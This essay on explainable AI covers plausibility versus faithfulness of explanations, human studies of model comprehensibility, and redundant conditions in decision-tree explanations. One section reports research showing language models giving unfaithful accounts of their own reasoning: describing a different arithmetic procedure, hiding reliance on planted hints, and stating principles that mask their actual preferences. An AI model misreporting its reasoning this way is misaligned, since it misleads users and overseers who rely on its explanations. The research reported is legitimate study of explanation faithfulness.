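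Another of their cases is a model that always predicts the most common outcome. If 90% of a lender's borrowers repay, the model approves everyone and is right nine times out of ten. Nobody could misapply it, but "most borrowers repay" is a poor explanation of why a particular borrower got a loan. Fürnkranz and colleagues consider such models implausible in most cases and hardly justifiable. "Hardly justifiable" doesn't follow easily from their definition. A model that approves everyone never treats a missed payment as a good sign, so it satisfies the lender's constraint. It conflicts with the lender's prior knowledge only if that knowledge includes a stronger requirement, such as that missed payments must affect the decision.

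A model can also be comprehensible and justifiable and still fail to win people over. A program called Explain-a-LOD searched public data for rules that might explain why some cities have a high quality of living. People gave high ratings to these rules:

- The quality of living is high if many events take place in the city.
- It is high if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics.
- It is low if the city is an African capital.

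People gave low ratings to other rules, such as one that predicted high quality of living for cities with at least one "record made" and at least 22 companies or organisations. Another unpopular rule predicted low quality for cities with no records made and an average January temperature of 16 degrees or less. Fürnkranz and colleagues regard all of these rules as easy to apply and consistent with prior knowledge, since the number of records made could reasonably be correlated with quality of living. The rules still differ in how readily people accept them, which is what the researchers mean by plausibility.

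The comparison is partly confounded by rule length, because the popular rules have one condition each and the unpopular ones have two. A rule's popularity also isn't evidence that its conditions cause the outcome. A city may get the Olympics because it is already a good place to live, and the rule about African capitals may appeal to some people because it matches a stereotype.

Usefulness also differs from plausibility, because an unbelievable explanation can be extremely useful. An engineer hunting for the odd-day bug needs exactly the explanation that a customer would find ridiculous. Fürnkranz and colleagues, however, count perceived usefulness as part of plausibility. They describe a model which predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be roughly the same as today's. It is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but it may not satisfy someone who wants an explanation for a weather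 forecast, which they treat as a failure to serve the user's purpose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use a separate word, "actionability", for whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them.

Researchers also disagree about whether comprehension or plausibility comes first. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, people have to comprehend a model before they can check it against what they know, and they won't find it plausible if it fails that check. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) instead makes plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility, on the grounds that it helps people make sense of what they read. Neither order seems to hold in general. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson who can't follow it, while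 a doctor would spot flawed reasoning in it. The weather rule is the opposite case, since people can follow it but don't believe it.

### Four combinations

The table gives an example of each combination of faithfulness and plausibility.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A lender's tree refuses an applicant, and the letter quotes her path: at least one missed payment and credit use above 50% | A model forecasts colder weather and the explanation quotes its rule: the date is an even number |
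| **Unfaithful** | A language model adds 36 and 59 in one way and describes another, the method that schools teach | An explanation of why a model rated a film review as negative highlights random punctuation marks |

The table includes the weather rule because it is hard to believe. A path with thirty tests could replace it as an example of an explanation that is hard to follow.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst of the four combinations in some settings. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. An implausible explanation, such as one that highlights only commas, would at least make the judge suspicious.

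### Language models' accounts of their own answers

People can ask a language model, a neural network that produces text, to explain its own answers. Researchers call the result a self-explanation. Many models also write out intermediate steps before answering, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such text is plausible because the models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from people's feedback on their responses, and so pick up ways of reasoning that people recognise. This training does not require an explanation to match the computation that produced the answer.

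The addition example in the table comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this description differs from the computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions.

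In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review many results of this kind. They call the model's account of its addition incomplete rather than false, which seems generous because the model described a different procedure from the one the tracing found. In other tests they review, researchers included an answer in the question as a hint. The models usually gave that answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful the models are.

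Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more to like. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 language models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and collected the answers and explanations. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

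(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that other models can't provide.

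But Mayne and colleagues call 5–15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The men died both times, so the answers fit a preference for sparing women better than they fit the stated principle. Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

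In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how such text affects readers. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, and gave each person eight problems from a dataset of Indian engineering entrance exam questions. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to check them. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones. Those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 75%, and those who also saw the model's reasoning trace accepted 76%.

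Palod and colleagues conclude that these explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures are slightly more favorable. The figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 54% to about 58% with the argument and hardly changed with the trace, so most of the extra acceptance was of correct answers. Still, people in both groups accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

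### How researchers measure plausibility

One common method compares an explanation with evidence that people have marked. Suppose a person marks "boring", "slow" and "plot" as the words that make a film review negative, and a model's explanation marks "boring", "slow", "visuals" and "but". Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, describe three standard scores for such a case:

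- Intersection over union divides the shared words by all the words that either side marked, here 2/5 or 0.4. Researchers often count only scores above a threshold such as 0.5 as a match, so this explanation would fail.
- Token F1 combines the share of the explanation's words that the person also marked (2 of 4) with the share of the person's words that the explanation found (2 of 3). The result here is 0.57.
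- The area under the precision–recall curve applies when the explanation gives every word a score. It measures how consistently the words that people marked rank above the rest.

Overlap and ranking scores can disagree badly. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of a hate-speech classifier, one using the words most annotators had marked and the other using every word any annotator had marked. The first scored much worse on overlap (0.14 against 0.50) but much better on ranking (0.75 against 0.24).

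People also disagree about which words mattered. Annotators' agreement was 0.49 for a set of English posts and 0.62 for a Portuguese set, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An explanation could therefore match one annotator exactly and still score poorly against the majority.

A more basic limitation is that nobody in this procedure judges whether the explanation is convincing. The score measures how closely the explanation matches what people would have pointed to. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that such prior knowledge is independent of the model, so a faithful explanation of a model that works in an unexpected way gets a bad score. If loan officers marked the features they would have relied on, a correct report of the odd-day bug would score zero.

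Some researchers have people rate explanations directly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) asked participants to answer the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a seven-point scale, and to ignore whether the prediction was correct. Others have people rate the answer instead. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), judges rated answers from "impossible" to "very likely" after reading an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, and the arguments influenced their ratings.

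Findings about explanations can depend on which question participants are asked. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants rated reasoning traces and summaries of them as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but the traces made them considerably more willing to accept the answers.

High ratings also don't show that people have understood much. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared people's ratings of explanations with how accurately they could predict the model's output. Answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlation with prediction accuracy was at most 0.24. This is a problem when researchers treat ratings as evidence of comprehension, but not when they use them to measure acceptance. Ratings also depend on who gives them, as with the layperson and the doctor, and Herrewijnen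 and colleagues recommend taking expertise into account when collecting them.

The remaining method is to have people choose between two explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible, on a five-level scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. They picked topics that participants would understand but couldn't judge reliably, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, so that people would have to rely on common sense. The instructions defined "plausible" with dictionary phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable". People may therefore have chosen the rule they thought was true of mushrooms, which isn't quite the same as the rule they would accept as the explanation for a prediction.

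A paired choice also shows only relative preference, and people may not believe even the rule they prefer. But comparison can reveal differences that people miss when they see one explanation at a time. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), false explanations lowered trust among people who ranked several responses side by side, while people who saw a single response tended to trust it whatever explanation came with it. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so her situation is probably closer to seeing a single response.

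### Explanations that help for the wrong reason

Researchers sometimes skip these measures and test whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, would pass easily because its highlights signal which answers are right. Suppose it classifies 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer will also be right 80 times, but a user who finds the punctuation unconvincing and reverses those 20 answers will get all 100 right.

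Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but they argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. This is slightly too strong. If content words accompanied 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, the same user would reverse 8 right answers and 6 wrong ones, leaving 78 right instead of 80. The correlation has to be strong enough that users fix more wrong answers than they reject right ones. Even then, the improvement isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

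Something similar happened in Palod and colleagues' experiment. People who saw arguments for and against each answer judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw no explanation, and their rate of accepting wrong answers fell to about 47%. DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments and had played no part in producing R1's answers.

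## Explanations too large or laborious to follow

If a lender sends a refused applicant the exact path that led to her refusal, and the path has thirty tests, she might give up halfway through, even though everything in the letter is true. She may also have to do arithmetic or look up terms she doesn't know.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers call linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque without saying what "interpretable" means. One common meaning is transparency, which Lipton divided into three properties:

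- **Simulatability** means that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. A test in a medical tree might read "blood pressure above 150", for example.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

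Algorithmic transparency matters to a lender that retrains its model every month, but it helps the applicant little. She can follow her letter only if she can do the calculation and knows what its parts mean.

Lipton guessed that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, and that few would claim anyone could contemplate a thousand at once. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees are therefore not interpretable by form alone, since they can be too large to follow. In a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton omits the two figures but goes further, arguing that such large models could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability can depend on either the size of the model or the computation needed for one prediction.

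### Counting the work

As a decision tree gets deeper, its size grows much faster than the work needed to follow one prediction. If every test has two outcomes and every path has the same length, each extra level doubles the number of leaves but adds only one test to each path.

| Depth of tree | Tests on one path | Leaves in the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
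| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The first row is the lender's original tree, which tests missed payments and then either credit use or time in the job. Real trees are rarely full, so the last column is a maximum. An applicant could check a path of 20 tests in a few minutes, even if some of its conditions are unnecessary. But a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everyone has to read the whole tree.

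Trees can also be much bigger than the policy they express. Mues, Baesens and colleagues complain that trees tend to contain copies of the same subtree and can become too large for experts to validate. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and high credit use, and also anyone with a new job and no savings. A tree that tests for missed payments first needs two copies of the tests for job and savings, one for people with no missed payments and one for people with a missed payment but low credit use. The tree has seven leaves with these two pairs of conditions, 15 with three pairs and 2,047 with ten. The ten-pair policy can be written as ten rules with two conditions each.

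A linear formula grows more slowly, but every prediction uses every feature. A formula with *n* features therefore takes *n* multiplications and *n* additions, including the one for the intercept. The lender's formula takes three of each. With 1,000 features, someone who needs five seconds per operation would spend nearly three hours on one applicant.

A small neural network can take far less work. Suppose the lender feeds its three features into three intermediate units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, and a final weighted sum combines the three results. That takes 12 multiplications, 12 additions and three comparisons with zero, or a little over two minutes at the same speed. Lipton's comparison therefore holds if simulatability is the test. But someone who finishes the sums still won't know what the intermediate numbers stand for, so the network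 does badly on decomposability.

Linear models can have the same problem. Lipton observes that they often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on nearly raw data. People construct these features from the original measurements. For example, the lender might replace credit use with the logarithm of its 90-day average divided by its variability over the past year. The formula would still have only three terms, and the lender could report the new feature's contribution exactly in the letter, but hardly any applicant could say what the number measured or how to change it.

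Meaningful names matter a good deal even in a simple tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) showed people the same tree with meaningful labels and with meaningless ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that the meaningful version was much more comprehensible, the average answer was 1.54. The average preference for a tree with four leaves over one with ten was 1.92, so people judged losing the meaningful labels to be almost as bad as more than doubling the number of leaves.

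### Can people run the model?

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to check the calculation and argue about how the score would change if a detail about the client were different.

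The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each person ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network on one case, then worked out the answer for a slightly changed case. The data were synthetic, with two to five features. For the regression and the network, participants got a worksheet with blanks to fill in and instructions for doing the last step in a search engine. The changed case came without blanks, so that people would reason from their earlier work instead of starting again.

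| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get half of them right. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed, only about 54% of participants could run the tree and about 27% could run the logistic regression. The logistic regression result is poor for a formula with at most five features, far fewer than Lipton's 20. On the changed case, the neural network score was indistinguishable from guessing.

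Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that a computer performs for each prediction. In a tree, each test takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether this is a leaf, and choosing a branch. Reaching a leaf takes two more, so a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and a leaf at depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some needed over half an hour for a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The researchers suggest that the counts for the other models varied too little to show a trend, or that some participants never understood the task. The regressions and networks had no counts in common, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model.

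### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied one kind of model, a set of if-then rules, in several ways. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. A rule might recommend spices for a calm alien. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for more than five minutes on any question.

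Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra item in a rule's recommendation added about two. A newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several lines made no significant difference.

Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name than when the conditions were written out each time. Lage and colleagues suspect that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. If the same is true of loan letters, a lender that defines "unstable credit history" at the top and uses the phrase below may save space but make the letter slower to read.

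None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the practice questions had already screened out most of the people who struggled, so any difficulty probably showed up as longer response times. People did make more mistakes on questions where they had to work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer, which is roughly what a refused applicant wants to know about her own case.

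Piltaver and colleagues asked similar questions about trees that classify animals into groups such as birds and amphibians. Their survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, of whom 52 finished it. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Difficulty depended most on how deep in the tree a person had to go to find the answer. In the simplest task, classifying one animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. Still, nearly 98% of the answers were right.

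The result was different when people rated how comprehensible a whole tree was. Across 11 trees, the ratings correlated 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. This fits the difference between following one prediction and reading the whole model. An applicant who asks about her own case should care about the length of her path, while a regulator should care about the number of leaves. A lender that reports only one of these figures could mislead either of them about how hard the tree is to read.

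### Tables, trees and rules

The same model can also be easier or harder to read depending on how someone writes it down. The lender's original tree fits into a decision table, in which exactly one row applies to each person:

| Missed a payment? | Credit use above 50%? | Under a year in the job? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Either | Approve |
| No | Either | Yes | Refuse |
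| No | Either | No | Approve |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, rules with ordinary conditions, and rules with oblique conditions, which test a weighted sum of several features, such as 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × credit use > 2. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with any other format, and voted them the easiest to use.

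Piltaver and colleagues note that the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. Their tasks included classifying a case and checking whether two models were equivalent. Tables may lose their advantage as models grow, because a table that lists every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows.

Respondents to Piltaver and colleagues' survey preferred a tree drawn as a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points on the seven-point scale, a larger margin than for a tree with four leaves over one with ten. They had seen diagrams in that style throughout the survey, which probably exaggerated the preference. Still, a lender that wants a more readable explanation might do better to redraw its tree before pruning it.

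### Pricing apartments with a visible model

All of these experiments measure whether people can use a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also measured whether people accept a model's predictions and whether they notice when the model is badly wrong. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

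Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Some saw a model with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Others saw a model with eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers also chose the apartments and rounded the predictions so that both models almost always gave the same price. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the model looked.

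In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The difference between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the difference between the prediction and their own estimate measured how closely they followed it.

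People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions much better than the other groups. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations of participants' average errors in the first experiment and about 1.0 in the second. The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. But people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than every other group, including people who saw no weights. They could have calculated the answer exactly, but presumably few were willing to multiply eight awkward numbers for each of twelve apartments, and the display didn't help them estimate.

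Seeing a small model's weights didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. Yet in each of the first three experiments, how far people strayed from the predictions differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations between those who saw a two-feature model with visible weights and those who saw an eight-feature model with hidden ones. The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The difference between the two groups was again not significant.

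That comparison changes both the number of features and whether people could see the weights, and the figures for all four groups show a less clear pattern. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights strayed slightly further from the predictions than people who didn't, by about the same amount with two features as with eight. In the third, people who saw the weights appear to have moved slightly more towards the predictions, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Seeing the weights may therefore have a small effect on whether people follow a model, but not always in the same direction.

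### The apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers ended the sequence with two odd apartments, one of them an invented one-bedroom of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The two-feature model prices the bathrooms alone at $1,050,000 and the whole apartment at about $1.5 million, because it doesn't account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use. The weights give anyone who sees them enough information to find this mistake.

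In the first experiment, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who didn't. The difference was about $37,000, which is small next to a price of $1.5 million, but it appeared again in the second experiment and, under simpler conditions, in the fourth. It did not appear in the third. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

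| Experiment | Procedure | How much less people corrected the price when they saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess the model's prediction first | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | Estimate every price before meeting the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4 | No guessing and no warning | 0.37 |
| 4 | No guessing, with a warning that the apartment is unusual | 0.00 (not significant) |

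The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. There was no significant difference for it in either of the first two experiments, and the researchers think it may not have been strange enough.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. They think people busy with the weights fail to notice that the apartment is unusual, and a warning brings their attention back to it. The last two rows of the table support the claim about attention. Overload is less convincing, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, whose display adds just three numbers. People may have been looking at the sum instead of the apartment. Both explanations support the researchers' suggestions to flag unusual cases, have people make their own estimate first, and hide the weights until someone asks for them.

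### Lay readers and invented data

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople who saw each model for a few minutes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that data scientists or experts in the field might behave differently. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents included researchers with doctorates in data mining. These experts did somewhat better than students at saying which of an animal's properties would have to change for the tree to classify it differently (96% correct against 83%). They did much better at finding an unusual property of a class, which requires looking over most of the tree (89% against 64%). The results from laypeople therefore probably understate what a trained auditor can do with a large tree. But the lay participants are a reasonable match for a refused applicant, who is normally a layperson reading one letter.

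Practice may help laypeople too. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's. The researchers suspect these participants had learned the formula's weights and were using them. A loan officer who applies the same short formula every day would presumably learn it as well.

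Lage and colleagues invented aliens so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge, and Slack and colleagues used synthetic data for the same reason. The unfamiliar data help these studies measure how well people can follow a model, but the studies can't measure whether people would believe it, because participants have no grounds to doubt a rule such as "calm aliens like spices". A loan applicant does have views about what makes someone a bad risk, and a short, clear rule may be the easiest kind for her to reject. People sometimes even prefer the longer of two rules.

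In the apartment experiments, which used a familiar subject, making the model easier to follow did little to make people more willing to accept it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. A lender that cuts its formula from eight features to two can expect applicants to predict its decisions better, but has little reason from these experiments to expect them to accept more of those decisions.

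## Tree paths and rules that say more than the reason

An explanation may be long because the decision depends on many things, but a tree path can also be long because it includes conditions that made no difference. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of four problems: a recent bankruptcy, an unpaid court judgment, three or more missed payments, or credit use above 90%. The lender's tree checks for them in that order, with a refusal at the first problem and an approval if there are none. An applicant whose only problem is 95% credit use gets a path with four conditions: no recent bankruptcy, no unpaid judgment, fewer than three missed payments, and credit use above 90%.

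The path accurately records the tests, but credit use above 90% would have led to a refusal whatever the other three results were. A letter that quotes the whole path presents her clean record as three of the four reasons for refusing her.

### What is enough for the decision

A sufficient reason leaves such conditions out. Write κ(x) for the model's decision about an applicant x, and c for its decision about this one. A set S of conditions that she meets is enough for the decision if

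for every possible applicant x who meets all the conditions in S, κ(x) = c.

A set of conditions S is a sufficient reason if it is enough to guarantee the prediction but would no longer be enough if any single condition were removed. A condition is redundant if the others are still enough. Here the sufficient reason is credit use above 90%, and the other three conditions are redundant.

"Every possible applicant" means every combination of feature values, including ones that no real person has. A condition can therefore count as necessary solely because of an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with ten years in the same job.

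Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that reordering the tests doesn't remove the redundancy. If a lender has m alarms instead of four, a "yes" on whichever alarm is tested first settles the decision, and a "no" leaves the same task with m − 1 alarms. Every tree that decides all cases correctly and has no pointless tests, including the smallest one, is therefore a single chain with one refusal at each step. An applicant who sets off only the last alarm gets a path with m conditions, although one would be enough. Changing the order only changes which applicants get the long explanations.

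*On Explaining Decision Trees*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), used a policy made of pairs of conditions, like the one in the previous section that refuses people who have a missed payment and high credit use, or a new job and no savings. The tree path for someone with a missed payment, low credit use, a new job and no savings can include all four conditions, but the new job and lack of savings are enough for a refusal. Adding more pairs makes the longest path longer, but the sufficient reason still has two conditions.

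### Five conditions reduced to two

A tree that Izza and colleagues took from another paper shows how to find the redundant conditions. It predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe, and was built by a program designed to produce small, accurate trees. It tests only whether X holds the centre and each of the four corners. On one board, X holds the two right-hand corners but not the centre or the left-hand corners. The path for that board tests all five squares and ends in "win".

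Three other paths in the tree end in "no win". The board can't follow any of them, because at least one of its conditions conflicts with each:

| Path to "no win" | Conditions on the board's path that block it |
|---|---|
| No X in the centre, top left or bottom right | X holds bottom right |
| No X in the centre or top left; X in bottom right; no X in bottom left or top right | X holds top right |
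| No X in the centre; X in top left; no X in bottom left or top right | X doesn't hold top left; X holds top right |

As with the two equivalent trees earlier, the procedure drops one condition at a time and restores it if dropping it opens a path to a different outcome. Dropping the centre condition opens no such path, so it stays out. The top-left condition also stays out, because the top-right condition still blocks the third path. Dropping the bottom-right condition opens the first path, so the procedure restores it. The bottom-left condition can go, but the top-right condition has to stay because dropping it would open the second path. That leaves X holding the two right-hand corners, which is enough for the tree to predict a win whatever is on the other three squares it tests.

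The short version also makes the tree's flaw easier to see than the full path does, where a reader could miss it among five conditions. Holding two corners doesn't win tic-tac-toe, since O may hold the square between them, and the tree is right only 83% of the time. Removing redundant conditions can therefore make an explanation less believable, even though it is easier to follow.

Izza and colleagues show that the time needed to remove redundant conditions from one path grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features. A path with six features in a tree with 45 nodes needs at most 270 node visits. In their experiments with Interpretable AI, a commercial tree-building program, removing the redundant conditions took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, while training took about 70 seconds.

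Simplifying a whole tree is much harder. McTavish and colleagues used a method from the 1950s to rewrite each tree as the shortest possible list of alternative sets of conditions. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, that method can handle only a few tens of yes-or-no variables in practice. But a lender that only has to explain one refusal doesn't need to simplify the whole tree.

The procedure only looks for reasons among the conditions on the path, so it can miss something the applicant needs to know. The lender's original tree first tests for a missed payment. If there is one, it tests for credit use above 50%; if not, it tests for less than a year in the job. Suppose someone has a missed payment, 60% credit use and six months in her job. Her path gives the missed payment and the credit use as reasons, and neither is redundant. But her credit use and short time in the job are together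 enough for a refusal on either branch, so the lender will still refuse her if she clears the missed payment. Izza and colleagues leave out such reasons because they explain little about why cases on that path get their prediction. That may suit someone studying the tree, but it is a real omission in a letter to the applicant.

### How common redundant conditions are

Izza and colleagues built trees from 67 public datasets with Interpretable AI and with an older program, ITI. On average, 32% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 47% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant condition. These paths covered an average of 20% and 38% of the feature space, respectively. Coverage here gives equal weight to every possible combination of feature values, so it isn't the share of real people who would get a redundant explanation.

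Interpretable AI's tree for a lending dataset had 23 paths. Of these, 73% were redundant, and the redundant paths covered 80% of the feature space, but on average only a quarter of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary. No path had more than six tests, so a typical letter would lose one or two conditions.

Trees designed to be as small as possible had the same problem. Four published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees had five to nine paths each, and 18 of the 29 paths were redundant (55% to 75% in each tree). Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers. Every one has at least one redundant path, though many have only three or four paths.

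Not every tree has redundant conditions. Interpretable AI's tree for recognising handwritten digits had none in its 61 paths, probably because it chooses among ten outcomes instead of two. Ignoring a test is safe only if the cases on its other branch would get the same prediction, which is less likely when there are more possible predictions.

The most extreme cases come from very deep trees. Izza and colleagues report more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones in some examples, but the largest ratio they print is exactly seven, for a path of length 40 with a sufficient reason of 5 features. That path probably involves fewer than 40 different features, because the path lengths seem to count every test, and deep ITI trees often test one feature several times, such as whether someone is under 60 and later whether she is under 40.

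A path can also contain several sufficient reasons. In one of the deep trees, a path of length 10 had 39, each with two to four features. The procedure returns only one, which may be twice as long as the shortest.

*No silver bullet* (2023), a later paper from this line of research, describes a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease whose longest paths have 19 tests. The researchers couldn't get a machine-readable copy of the tree, so they checked one of these paths by hand. They found at least 10 redundant conditions, which leaves at most nine that a doctor would need to read.

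### Rules that depend on earlier rules

In a rule list, the rule that applied can include too little as well as too much. The lender's four-rule list refused the original applicant under rule 3, for credit use above 50%. The complete explanation given earlier added that rules 1 and 2 didn't apply because she had fewer than three missed payments and less than ten years in the job. But the condition about missed payments is redundant, because rule 1 is also a refusal and more missed payments wouldn't have changed the decision. Her sufficient reason is that she has less than ten years in the job and credit use above 50%.

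*No silver bullet* gives a method that people can follow by hand. They start with the conditions of the rule that applied, and for each earlier rule with a different outcome, they add one condition that kept that rule from applying. The result is always enough to guarantee the decision, and for the lender's list it is exactly the sufficient reason.

It doesn't always work so neatly. This list is a shortened version of an example from the paper, with loan conditions in place of its abstract features:

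1. If the applicant is an existing customer and has a guarantor, approve.
2. Else, if she is self-employed, has missed a payment and has high credit use, refuse.
3. Else, if she has a guarantor, approve.
4. Else, if she has missed a payment and has high credit use, refuse.
5. Else, approve.

A new customer is self-employed and has a missed payment, high credit use and no guarantor. Rule 2 applies to her, but its three conditions aren't enough for a refusal, because an existing customer with a guarantor could meet all of them and still get the loan under rule 1. Adding "no guarantor" rules out rule 1 and makes the explanation sufficient. It also makes her self-employment redundant, since rule 4 would refuse her even if she weren't self-employed. The sufficient reason is therefore that she has a missed payment, high credit use and no guarantor. This includes a condition that isn't in rule 2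 and leaves out one that is. To find it, a reader has to look at the rules after rule 2 as well as the one before it.

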